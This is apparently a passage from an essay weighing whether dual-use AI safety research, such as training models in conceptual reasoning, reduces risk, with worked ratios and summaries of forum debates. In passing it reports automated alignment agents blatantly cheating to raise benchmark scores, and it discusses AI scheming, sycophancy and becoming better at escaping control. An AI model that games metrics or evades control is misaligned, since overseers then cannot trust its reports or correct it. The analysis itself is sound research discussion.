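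Whether such training reduces risk depends on how much it speeds up each kind of research. Let a be the share by which it makes safety work faster and b the share by which it makes capability work faster. Without the training, the safety work would take another t_f years and AGI would arrive in t_g years. If a and b are small, the safety work finishes about a·t_f years sooner and AGI arrives about b·t_g years sooner. Safety therefore gains on AGI if

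a·t_f > b·t_g

In the running example, t_f is 20 years and t_g is 10. If a is 10 percent and b is 15 percent, the safety work takes 18.2 years and AGI arrives in 8.7. The safety work still finishes far too late, but the gap shrinks from 10 years to about 9.5, even though the training helps capability research more than safety research.

The half year is also less useful than it looks, because much of the time saved comes after AGI has arrived. Without the training, the world in the example produces 100 units of safety work a year for ten years before AGI, or 1,000 in total. With the training, it produces 110 units a year, but AGI arrives after 8.7 years, so the total is only 957. The training increases the amount of safety work done before AGI only if a is greater than b.

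The two conditions agree when t_f and t_g are equal, and a small change can affect the outcome only when they are nearly equal. Someone who doesn't know how much safety work remains should therefore ask whether a is greater than b. When safety is behind, this test is stricter than the condition on dates.

Both shares depend on how much of each kind of research needs the skill. If training doubles the speed of conceptual work, and conceptual work takes up 20 percent of the time in safety research, then a is about 11 percent. If conceptual work takes up 5 percent of the time in capability research, b is under 3 percent. But if it takes up 30 percent, b is about 18 percent and the training does harm.

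Dai's proposal works differently because a pause would lengthen t_g. If the training didn't help safety research but brought AGI 1.3 years closer, it would have to raise the probability of a five-year pause by about 26 percentage points for the expected delay to offset those 1.3 years.

Greenblatt and Stastny hope for much more than a steady 10 percent. In their scenario, safety research becomes many times faster once AI can do it without waiting for people. Suppose the safety work needs 20 years at today's pace. After 9 years, AI can take it over and do it ten times as fast, and a year later, AI capable of causing a catastrophe arrives. By then the world will have done 9 + 10 = 19 years' worth of work, one year too little.

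If better training brings the handover forward to year 8 and the dangerous AI still arrives in year 10, the total is 8 + 20 = 28 years' worth of work, well above the 20 needed. But if the training also brings the dangerous AI forward by more than 0.8 years, the total falls below 20 and the work is unfinished again. So the training has to bring the handover forward by clearly more than it brings the dangerous AI forward.

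To reduce risk, the company also has to hand safety research over to AI systems sooner. If it hands the work over on a fixed date, the systems may do it better, but they are no less capable in other ways and may be better at scheming. If it never hands the work over, people checking it remain the bottleneck.

### Does the training stay narrow?

In 2026 critics and defenders of the idea argued on the forum LessWrong about how large b would be. One critic thought AI systems are bad at alignment research for much the same reasons they are bad at AI research in general: they judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy concepts and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing any of these weaknesses would probably help both kinds of research.

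*Anti-Slop Interventions?* earlier accepted a similar overlap but drew a more hopeful conclusion. It considers the possibility that the most likely route to catastrophe is "slop" (AI work that looks good but isn't) rather than scheming. Capability and alignment researchers would then want some of the same improvements. This shared interest would make it easier to get companies to adopt them, but it would also raise b.

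A defender who had worked on a decision-theory dataset replied that the critic was confusing philosophy with creativity. In mathematics or programming, developers can let a model try a problem a huge number of times and reward the rare attempt that contains a clever new idea, because a computer can check which attempts work. Nobody can reliably identify such attempts in philosophy, so a company that wanted more creative AI engineers would train them on problems with checkable answers. The defender added that some philosophical questions concern what to value, so skill at answering them does not necessarily help predict the result of an experiment.

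Another participant asked how AI with the philosophical ability of a human expert would help anyone make the next discovery comparable to the attention mechanism. The critic answered that this depends on what people mean by philosophy. Skill at AI safety strategy alone might not help much with AI research, though it would have other dangerous uses. But the ability to reason well about questions whose answers can't be checked might help a model design new architectures or find ways for AI to keep learning after training.

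They also disagreed about how far a method would spread. The critic's example was the instruction "let's think step by step", which seemed a harmless way to get more careful answers from a model but helped lead to today's reasoning models. If researchers find a technique that improves philosophical reasoning, companies can try it on everything else.

The defender accepted that techniques usually spread and proposed building datasets instead. Philosophers could record their discussions, or researchers could write prompts and grading instructions that adapt an existing training method to philosophy. Capability researchers had often told the defender that a philosophy dataset was too far from the tasks their users cared about to help much. One exception to this pattern is training a model to follow instructions, which improves its behavior on a huge range of tasks.

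The Conceptual Reasoning Index takes the dataset approach. For its largest part, expert researchers rated the quality of 1,461 arguments against 560 written positions. A model does well if its own ratings are close to theirs. The other parts test whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent and whether it can answer difficult questions in decision theory. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues estimated that the best achievable score was about 91.

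Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks but scored lower than Opus 5 on this one. Meta and Google also had models that outscored the rest of their company's models on other benchmarks but not on this one. This suggests that conceptual reasoning is at least partly separate from general ability, though it doesn't show how much a particular philosophy dataset would improve a model's AI research.

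### Can the work be both tractable and redundant?

Defenders often say that a small group can greatly improve AI's conceptual reasoning because companies neglect it. They also say that the group will barely affect general capabilities because companies already spend enormous sums on them. The critic found it hard to believe all of the following:

- Improving conceptual reasoning is easy.
- Conceptual reasoning overlaps with the skills that AI research needs.
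- Nobody can easily improve those AI research skills any further.

If the skills overlap, an easy improvement in one should be an easy improvement in the other.

The defender answered with an analogy about Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of those speakers could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu. Debating ethics in English takes many of the same skills, but the speaker couldn't make the model much better at it, because companies have already worked so hard on that.

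This answer works, because two tasks can share many skills without sharing the one that needs improvement. A model debating in Ainu needs to know ethics, logic and Ainu, and only the Ainu is easy to improve. All three claims can therefore be true of conceptual reasoning if something specific to it, such as a lack of good examples, holds models back. The defender recalled older Claude models sometimes choosing an action "because 0>1" during work on the decision-theory dataset, but didn't remember such mistakes in ordinary mathematics. The models apparently had the general skill but failed to use it in an unfamiliar setting, so a little training there might help a lot.

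The defender's argument fails if the easy improvement is a general one that companies have overlooked. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns against assuming that companies overlook nothing, because markets become efficient only when well-informed people work to make them so. For example, one researcher knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream. The defender's argument is therefore much stronger for a set of rated philosophical arguments than for a new training method.

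Teaching a skill also has less benefit if companies would have taught it anyway. The training in the example makes safety work 10 percent faster and capability work 15 percent faster. If companies would have produced 30 percent of the safety effect and 90 percent of the capability effect without it, the training itself adds 7 percent to the speed of safety work (a) and 1.5 percent to the speed of capability work (b), so it passes. If they would have produced 90 percent of both effects, it adds 1 percent and 1.5 percent, and still fails the stricter condition.

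Companies are already working on the capability effect. Lermen (2026) cites a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, of a fully automated research system by 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. An outside group can't add much to an effort of this size. If these predictions are right, it also has very little time to improve conceptual reasoning before AI takes over AI research.

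But models' conceptual reasoning is improving too. Cooper and colleagues found that scores on their index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. They loosely estimated that scores on the rated arguments would start to level off near the ceiling about a year later. If ordinary progress brings models that far by late 2027, a dataset that gets them there a few months sooner has a much smaller effect than its scores suggest.

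Oesterheld tries to avoid this problem by choosing which skills to improve. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a description of a research fellowship, gives the aim as improving skills that are good for the future but that companies' usual training will neglect or even damage. For example, training a model to please its users can make it sycophantic, which is bad for philosophy.

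When a skill is neglected, teaching it to an AI can be more dangerous as well as more useful. The defender in the LessWrong debate worried most about abilities that would help an AI take over but that companies have little reason to train, such as finding weaknesses in the systems people use to control AI. Since nobody else is improving these abilities much, even a small group could improve them a lot. A condition based only on the speed of research would not cover this risk, because an AI could become better at escaping control without making AGI arrive any sooner.

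### Time and trust

The critic's other objections were about a. Some ways of reducing risk depend on calendar time, and AI systems that are better at research may not speed them up. For instance, a treaty that takes nine years to negotiate would be ready a year before AGI in the running example. If b is 15 percent, AGI arrives after 8.7 years and the treaty is nearly four months late, however large a is for technical research.

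AI could help with some of this work. But the critic doubted that having AI from six months in the future would make it much easier to get laws through Congress, whereas it would help AI companies a lot. AI that is good at lobbying wouldn't necessarily help the people who want a pause, because the companies opposed to one would have the best models and the most computing power. The defender thought it would be better to train AI to judge whether a pause is a good idea, which should help whichever side is right.

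The critic also thought that trust, rather than skill, would limit how much safety work people could leave to AI. Current models can be sycophantic and dishonest, and people can't safely rely on a brilliant alignment researcher that might be misleading them. If people have to check everything, a more skilled AI speeds up the work only slightly. For example, if an AI does a year's worth of conceptual work in 0.05 years and people need half a year to check it, the work takes 0.55 years, which is 1.8 times as fast as without AI. If better training then doubles the AI's speed, the work takes 0.525 years, which is only 1.9 times as fast as without AI.

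Half a year may be optimistic. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that in some areas, people would need many months or even years to check several years' worth of work, because they would have to absorb so much context. For most of their argument, they assume somebody has already dealt with scheming. They think that if a developer tries hard to reduce risk and has months of lead time, most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. On the default path, somewhat more of it comes from AI that isn't aligned, wise or competent enough for the job. Training in judgment would therefore address a larger share of the risk at less careful companies, but they seem less likely to provide it.

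The defender replied that today's models are already aligned enough for extra skill to be useful, and cited Claude Opus 5.5, which is much more helpful in experimental alignment research than Opus 4.1. This is a good reply for experiments whose results people can check, but it is weaker for the philosophical and strategic questions that the proposal is mainly about, where a mistake could go unnoticed.

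AI can also mislead people without intending to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents take over alignment research, they could produce a convincing case that a dangerous system is safe even if none of them is scheming. The work would contain errors that nobody notices, and these would be correlated, partly because the agents share weights and training data. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases, but three copies of the same model might all miss it nearly 10 percent of the time. People who treated the copies as independent would greatly overestimate how much safety work was finished.

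### What automated researchers could do in 2026

Experiments in 2026 gave some idea of which parts of safety research AI could already speed up. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic, described AI agents that tried to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. A benchmark measured each failure, so the agents could propose a method, test it and try again.

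The agents succeeded with all ten. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that 28 experienced researchers developed for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each, did worse. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the safety gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

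The agents did similarly well on a different problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that their agents outperformed human researchers on this problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

These results are good evidence that AI can make safety work much faster when the goal is a number an agent can keep trying to improve. They probably exaggerate the advantage over people, since eight hours is very short for a research project. They also give little support for special training in conceptual reasoning, because the agents in the ten-failure experiment were versions of Claude, a general-purpose model. Ordinary progress already seems to be producing some of this ability.

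In the ten-failure experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the agents' fixes preserved the treated models' general capabilities. They didn't measure b, which depends on what similar agents can do for capability research. Much of that research also consists of trying changes and keeping the ones that raise a score, so b could easily be as large as a.

An agent can get a higher score without solving the problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases from Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The models sometimes cheated blatantly to raise a score, and often misunderstood what a metric was supposed to measure.

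Deciding which projects are worth doing is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for experimental safety research experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only the 92 pairs on which they had strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

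With only 92 pairs, coin flips would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time. Agreeing with experts also doesn't guarantee being right, since experts can share a mistaken fashion. One reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

If Fable 5 is worse than human experts at this, safety research still needs people to choose its projects, which limits a. Teaching models to choose well could raise a, but the TASTE results give no evidence that anyone knows how to teach them.

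Better judgment of research could also raise b. *TastyBench* tested models' taste in AI research by asking which papers would attract citations fastest, and found them quite bad at it, though it notes that citations are probably a flawed measure. Capability research may therefore be short of the same skill. To find out whether taste in safety research is separate from taste in capability research, researchers could train a model on safety experts' preferences and test whether it also got better at picking promising capability projects.

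## Choosing projects when the ratio is uncertain

Even experienced researchers often disagree about which of two safety projects is more promising. With a dual-use project, they also have to guess how much it will advance capabilities and how high the benchmark is. Guesses about the benchmark can differ widely. One commenter on efforts to train more safety researchers thought a typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capability researchers, but didn't think 10 was crazy either.

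Even with the best available estimates, accepting every project whose estimated ratio beats the benchmark doesn't work well. It is the simplest rule, but estimation errors are more likely to make a chosen project look too good than too bad.

### Why the chosen project looks better than it is

Suppose a team has ten candidate projects and the benchmark is 5. Unknown to the team, every project has a ratio of 5, so none would change the total risk. The team's estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction, so each falls between 2.5 and 10. Every proportional error in that range is equally likely.

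At least one estimate will almost certainly exceed 5, and the highest of the ten will typically be about 9. Because the ten projects are equally good, a team that picks the one with the highest estimate is picking the one it overestimated most, while believing that it beats the benchmark by 80 percent.

The same process can make harmful projects look beneficial. If all ten projects had a true ratio of 3, the highest estimate would typically be about 5.5. It would exceed the benchmark about 76% of the time, and the team would then go ahead with a project that increases risk.

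One remedy is to get a second estimate from people who had no part in choosing the project. If the true ratio is 5, their estimate is as likely to be below 5 as above it. A second estimate helps only if these people don't share the first team's assumptions. Another remedy is to require an estimated ratio of 10 instead of 5. No break-even project can then pass, but a project with a true ratio of 7.5, which would lower risk, passes only 29 percent of the time.

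Choosing the project with the highest estimate does less damage when the candidates' true ratios differ widely. If one of the ten had a true ratio of 20, its estimate would be at least 10, and none of the break-even projects could have a higher one. This supports one writer's prediction about safety researchers inside AI companies, who often settle for a ratio just good enough to defend. The writer expects researchers who have many ideas and are willing to drop them to find better ratios than those committed to one big idea. Suppose true ratios are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1.25 and 20. A single idea then has an even chance of beating a benchmark of 5, while the best of ten ideas typically has a ratio of about 17. Even with errors of up to a factor of two, someone choosing among the ten would usually end up well above 5. But if the best estimate from a long search is only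 5.5, the researcher should suspect that none of the ideas was good enough.

Errors can also be biased in one direction. A commenter under *a note about differential technological development* pointed out that most of the ways a project might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can argue for any conclusion about it. They will tend to conclude that their own work is good on net. If this optimism inflated every estimate by half, the highest estimate among the ten break-even projects would be 14. The history in *What just happened?* suggests that such optimism is common.

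People may also underestimate how much a project would advance capabilities. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) now thinks it is wrong to argue, as many people do and Cameron D. once did, that safety researchers' ideas can't be new to capability researchers because capability researchers have thought about these questions more deeply. Some questions have so many parts, and so many plausible approaches, that an outsider can come up with something useful.

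### A rule stricter than its goal

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities or, more cautiously, to avoid general capabilities externalities. A researcher following the more cautious advice would look for a method that improves a safety measure but barely changes measures of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games.

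In an online discussion after ChatGPT's release, a defender of the stricter version explained why people might follow it even though the real goal is a better ratio. The defender used a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which determines whether a choice was good, and a decision procedure, which people use to make the choice. For example, speed limits are meant to prevent accidents, but drivers are asked to watch the speedometer rather than estimate their chance of crashing, because a driver in a hurry would estimate badly.

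By this reasoning, the criterion for good research is that it improves the ratio of safety to capabilities, but the procedure for choosing projects is to look for minimal capabilities externalities. The defender gave several reasons for separating the two: uncertainty, motivated reasoning, competition, and the large rewards for making models superhuman. The defender also cited scale, because if a great many people join safety research, they need a goal whose achievement others can measure. It is much easier for an outsider to check that a project left accuracy unchanged than to check that its benefits will one day outweigh its harms.

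A simple example shows when uncertainty alone favors the stricter rule. Suppose the benchmark is again 5 and a researcher can choose between these projects:

- A clean project adds 4 units of safety and no capability.
- A dual-use project adds 10 units of safety. It probably adds 1 unit of capability, for a net gain of 5, but it might add 4, for a net loss of 10.

The dual-use project is better on average only if the chance of the bad case is below about 7 percent, and few researchers could be that sure the bad case won't happen. But if the clean project added only 1 unit of safety, the dual-use project would be better as long as that chance was below about 27 percent. The strict rule therefore works best when good clean projects are available. The defender thought they were available in areas such as adversarial robustness, transparency and anomaly detection.

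A project can also seem not to advance capabilities because the researcher measured the wrong thing. Adversarial robustness may leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged, or even lower it, while making a product reliable enough to sell. The defender accepted that safety has commercial value but thought it affected timelines far less than direct capability work does. The defender argued that anyone who counted every such effect would also have to stop discussing existential risk, since this draws attention and investment to AI.

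This is a reasonable answer for most work, but it leaves out investment, the effect people worry about most with RLHF. The rule still catches RLHF because the defender's list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. It might miss a method that attracted as much money without raising any score on that list.

An area of safety research that adds little to capabilities may later add more. The defender couldn't name a case where interpretability had made a state-of-the-art model more accurate. Potts later listed several models that interpretability findings had improved, though improving a model is easier than improving the state of the art. The defender had allowed for such changes, saying that if adversarial robustness ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capability researchers would flood into the area and safety researchers should leave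 it.

### What the strict rule gives up

The main critic in the discussion, who had worked on human feedback early on, thought that avoiding all safety work that also advances capabilities would do far more harm than good. In the critic's view, it would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety, such as RLHF and robustness, for small delays in adoption.

The critic expected useful safety work to routinely advance capabilities too. Much of machine learning progresses by solving current problems, which companies also care about. Unreliable systems are hard to sell, so any method that makes practical systems more robust also makes them more valuable. If safety researchers avoid every such method, they may be left with problems that nobody can yet study well.

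The critic also rejected the ratio as the criterion, because it favors tiny clean projects over much larger ones with a small capability effect. The critic argued that people should instead subtract X times the acceleration of timelines from the safety progress, for some trade-off rate X. The benchmark comes from this net-value calculation.

Another comment put numbers on the whole field's externalities, using three quantities:

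- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which the commenter put at 1 to 10 percent.
- B is how much safety researchers who ignore externalities speed up capabilities, compared with working on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10 percent.
- C is the harm from a month of faster capability progress divided by the benefit from a month of faster safety progress. The commenter guessed 10.

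The harm from externalities is then about A × B × C times the benefit of safety research, or 1 to 10 percent of it. For example, if A and B are both 10 percent, a year of safety research brings capabilities forward by about 0.12 months. If a month of capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, this cancels 1.2 of the 12 months of safety progress.

The commenter thought the true figure was nearer 1 percent, since computing power and experience with products also drive AI progress. But the commenter guessed that avoiding externalities by giving up 30 percent of safety topics would set safety back at least two to four times as much as cutting all safety work by 30 percent, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

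At the low end of that guess, avoiding those topics loses 60 percent of the benefit. If it also removes all of the harm, avoidance is worthwhile only when the harm is more than 60 percent of the benefit. With A at 10 percent and C at 10, B would have to be above 0.6. The commenter thought that many people in the safety community put B at about 1, and at about 10 for good alignment work. So people who disagree about the strict rule may mostly be disagreeing about how effectively safety researchers advance capabilities compared with people who are trying to.

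Another participant thought that some of the most valuable ideas in AI came from safety researchers, with RLHF as the prime example. The critic replied that most of these researchers' clever ideas made no difference, because the field already paid too much attention to clever ideas and too little to building larger models. In the critic's view, safety-minded people who sped up AI did so mainly by correcting that mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Because they did this deliberately, the critic didn't count the speedup as an externality of safety research.

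A low average ratio of harm to benefit doesn't show that every project is harmless. Suppose a field's total harm is 10 percent of its total benefit, but nearly all the harm comes from one project in fifty, which supplies 2 percent of the benefit. That project does about five times as much harm as good, and researchers should avoid it even though the field as a whole does ten times as much good as harm. A low average is therefore a good reason not to avoid a whole topic, but a much weaker reason not to screen individual projects.

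The critic accepted a narrower restriction, that researchers shouldn't build larger models or otherwise improve capabilities just to study safety problems sooner. They should instead do the work that is possible with existing models and prepare for stronger ones. Deliberate scaling advances capabilities more than safety research does as a side effect, and researchers can usually wait for others to build the models. The narrower restriction therefore usually only delays research, whereas someone who avoids all work with externalities never gets to do that work.

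### Comparing a project with the next best one

Researchers also have to consider what else they could work on. Switching from a dual-use project to one that advances only safety avoids the harm from advancing capabilities, but it also gives up any extra safety benefit the dual-use project would have had. Switching is right only if the harm avoided is larger than the benefit lost.

Suppose the dual-use project adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. At a benchmark of 5, its capability effect does as much harm as losing 5 units of safety, so its net benefit is 5 units. If the best clean project would add 2 units of safety, the researcher should stay with the dual-use project. If the clean project would add 7, the researcher should switch, even though the dual-use project still reduces risk on net.

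People use opportunity costs to argue both for and against dual-use work. The critic in *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, part of the LessWrong debate about training AI in conceptual reasoning, objected that such training takes on unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising, though the critic was not confident that it would increase risk. The critic's examples of other work included making models less aware that they are being tested, and studying midtraining, a stage of training between the broad initial one and the final adjustments.

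The defender replied that people can say this about any project, since the alternatives have risks and difficulties of their own, and that pointing to them isn't enough. The defender cited the post "A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs" for the claim that the externalities of this training are small compared with its upside.

A small externality is a good reason to go ahead if the safety benefit is both large and well supported. In the example, the dual-use project is worth 5 units after subtracting the harm, and the weaker clean project is worth 2. But if the researcher has overestimated the dual-use project's safety benefit by a factor of two, its net value is zero and the clean project is better, even though the externality is no more than 1 unit of capability. So anyone defending the dual-use project has to show both that its safety benefit is real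 and that its externality is small.

The critic's argument depends just as heavily on the alternatives being equally productive. If they are, the choice depends only on the externality. Another commenter doubted that the alternatives were independent, because AI systems that were better at safety research could speed up work on the alternatives too.

Both sides could apply one of the critic's suggestions. People doing dual-use research could ask others to attack the idea, in public if it is safe to describe, and could register in advance how they will handle dangerous results. This would make it harder for them to change their standards after getting a result they wanted to use.

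### The cost of too much caution

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) argues that the alignment community had begun to treat slower AI progress as an end in itself. The post distinguishes government limits and agreements between companies from "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI risk leave AI research, avoid certain alignment topics or keep their findings to themselves. Unlike government limits, which can slow everyone, individual withdrawal removes only the people who worry about the risk.

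According to the post, this has several drawbacks. AI companies have fewer employees who care about catastrophe, and they hire fewer alignment researchers. Alignment researchers who work elsewhere have less computing power and less access to the strongest models. The people building those models stop reading alignment research, or never see it. Governments also become less likely to act, since public warnings about AI are taken more seriously when leading AI researchers sign them.

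Secrecy can also slow alignment research directly. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep most of its new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. The post quotes a later admission that the institute had been too cautious. Its staff had feared, without enough evidence, that their way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there.

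The post calls the benefit of withdrawal "a minor slowdown in AI progress" without giving a figure. The critic of the strict rule guessed that adding 10 percent more capability researchers would speed up progress by perhaps 3 percent. At the same rate, if 1 percent of capability researchers left, progress would slow by about 0.3 percent, or 11 days over ten years. If a week of delay adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success, as in the earlier illustration, this would add about 0.08 points. Withdrawal on that scale would be a mistake if the safety work or political influence lost would have added more than that. This seems likely for people who would have done good safety work, and much less likely for those who would have ended up doing ordinary capability research.

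A long reply in the comments accepted that these downsides were real but rejected any general policy. It said that someone who joins an AI company to promote safety should keep asking what they are actually working on and whether their colleagues' influence is changing their views in ways they wouldn't endorse. The reply also described a case where holding back has little downside. If an idea matters only if it is true, and anyone building AGI would have to discover it in that case, a safety researcher can wait until somebody else publishes it before openly discussing it or the safety work that depends on it.

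The post's author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce risk. The author thought fear makes them doubt an uncertain benefit but readily believe in an equally uncertain harm. This is the opposite of the bias the strict rule is meant to correct. Both biases seem plausible, perhaps in different people. Those with a favorite project are likely to overrate it, while those choosing whether to enter the field may be too afraid of doing harm. But the advice to ignore timelines goes too far because, as the reply's author pointed out, timelines affect risk.

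Judging each case separately takes time and leaves more room for bias, so a fixed rule would be attractive if it had little downside. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used a model to compare constant-share rules for dividing a company's computing power. Among these rules, committing to one before knowing how well safety research will work had little downside, unless safety research also advanced capability. The model doesn't cover the choice of individual projects, but it suggests that fixed commitments are least reliable for dual-use research.

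*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* requires more than a merely plausible argument for advancing capabilities, which is stricter than relying on ordinary estimates but less strict than a ban. One way to apply this is to accept a project only if it still beats the benchmark on a pessimistic estimate. A project with a large enough margin could pass even if it advanced capabilities noticeably.

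### One project under each rule

Suppose a team wants to develop a training method that gets AI agents to check with a person before they do anything irreversible, such as deleting a database. The agents would do less damage. They would also finish more ordinary tasks because they would ruin less of their own work, and companies would trust them with longer jobs.

The team estimates that the method would add 18 units of safety and 2 of capability. The benchmark is 5, so the net value is 18 − 5 × 2 = 8 units of safety. The team's best clean alternative is a test that shows which irreversible actions an agent takes without asking. It would add 6 units of safety and have no measurable effect on capabilities.

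The team chose the training method from ten candidates because it had the highest estimated ratio, 9. If estimates could be off by a factor of two, the best of ten break-even projects would also appear to have a ratio of about 9. To allow for this, we can suppose that the estimate is equally likely to be right or the project to only break even, which gives an expected value of 4.

| Rule | How the training method does | Decision |
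|---|---|---|
| Beat the benchmark | The ratio is 9, above 5 | Accept |
| Beat the benchmark on a pessimistic estimate | Halving the ratio gives 4.5, below 5 | Reject |
| Keep externalities minimal | Agents score higher on ordinary tasks | Reject |
| Avoid only deliberate capability work | The capability gain is a side effect | Accept |
| Compare with the next best project, taking estimates at face value | 8 units against 6 | Accept |
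| Compare with the next best project, allowing for selection | 4 units against 6 | Reject |

Under the first and fourth rules, the team would choose the training method without comparing it to the alternative, even if the test were worth 20 units. Under the strict rule, the team would make the opposite error and reject the training method even if the test were worth only 1 unit. In that case, it would give up 3 units on average.

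The last comparison uses the most information, but it depends on a guess about how much of the apparent advantage comes from selection. If the training method had been the team's only idea, its value would stay at 8, with no adjustment for being the best of ten. The estimate for the test could also be too high. If the test were worth 3 units, the training method would be the better choice even after the adjustment.

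The team could learn more by asking outsiders to estimate both projects' net value without seeing its figures. If the outsiders also put the training method near 8 and the test near 6, the team should develop the method. If they estimate that the method only breaks even, the team should build the test, even though the original estimate was almost twice the benchmark.
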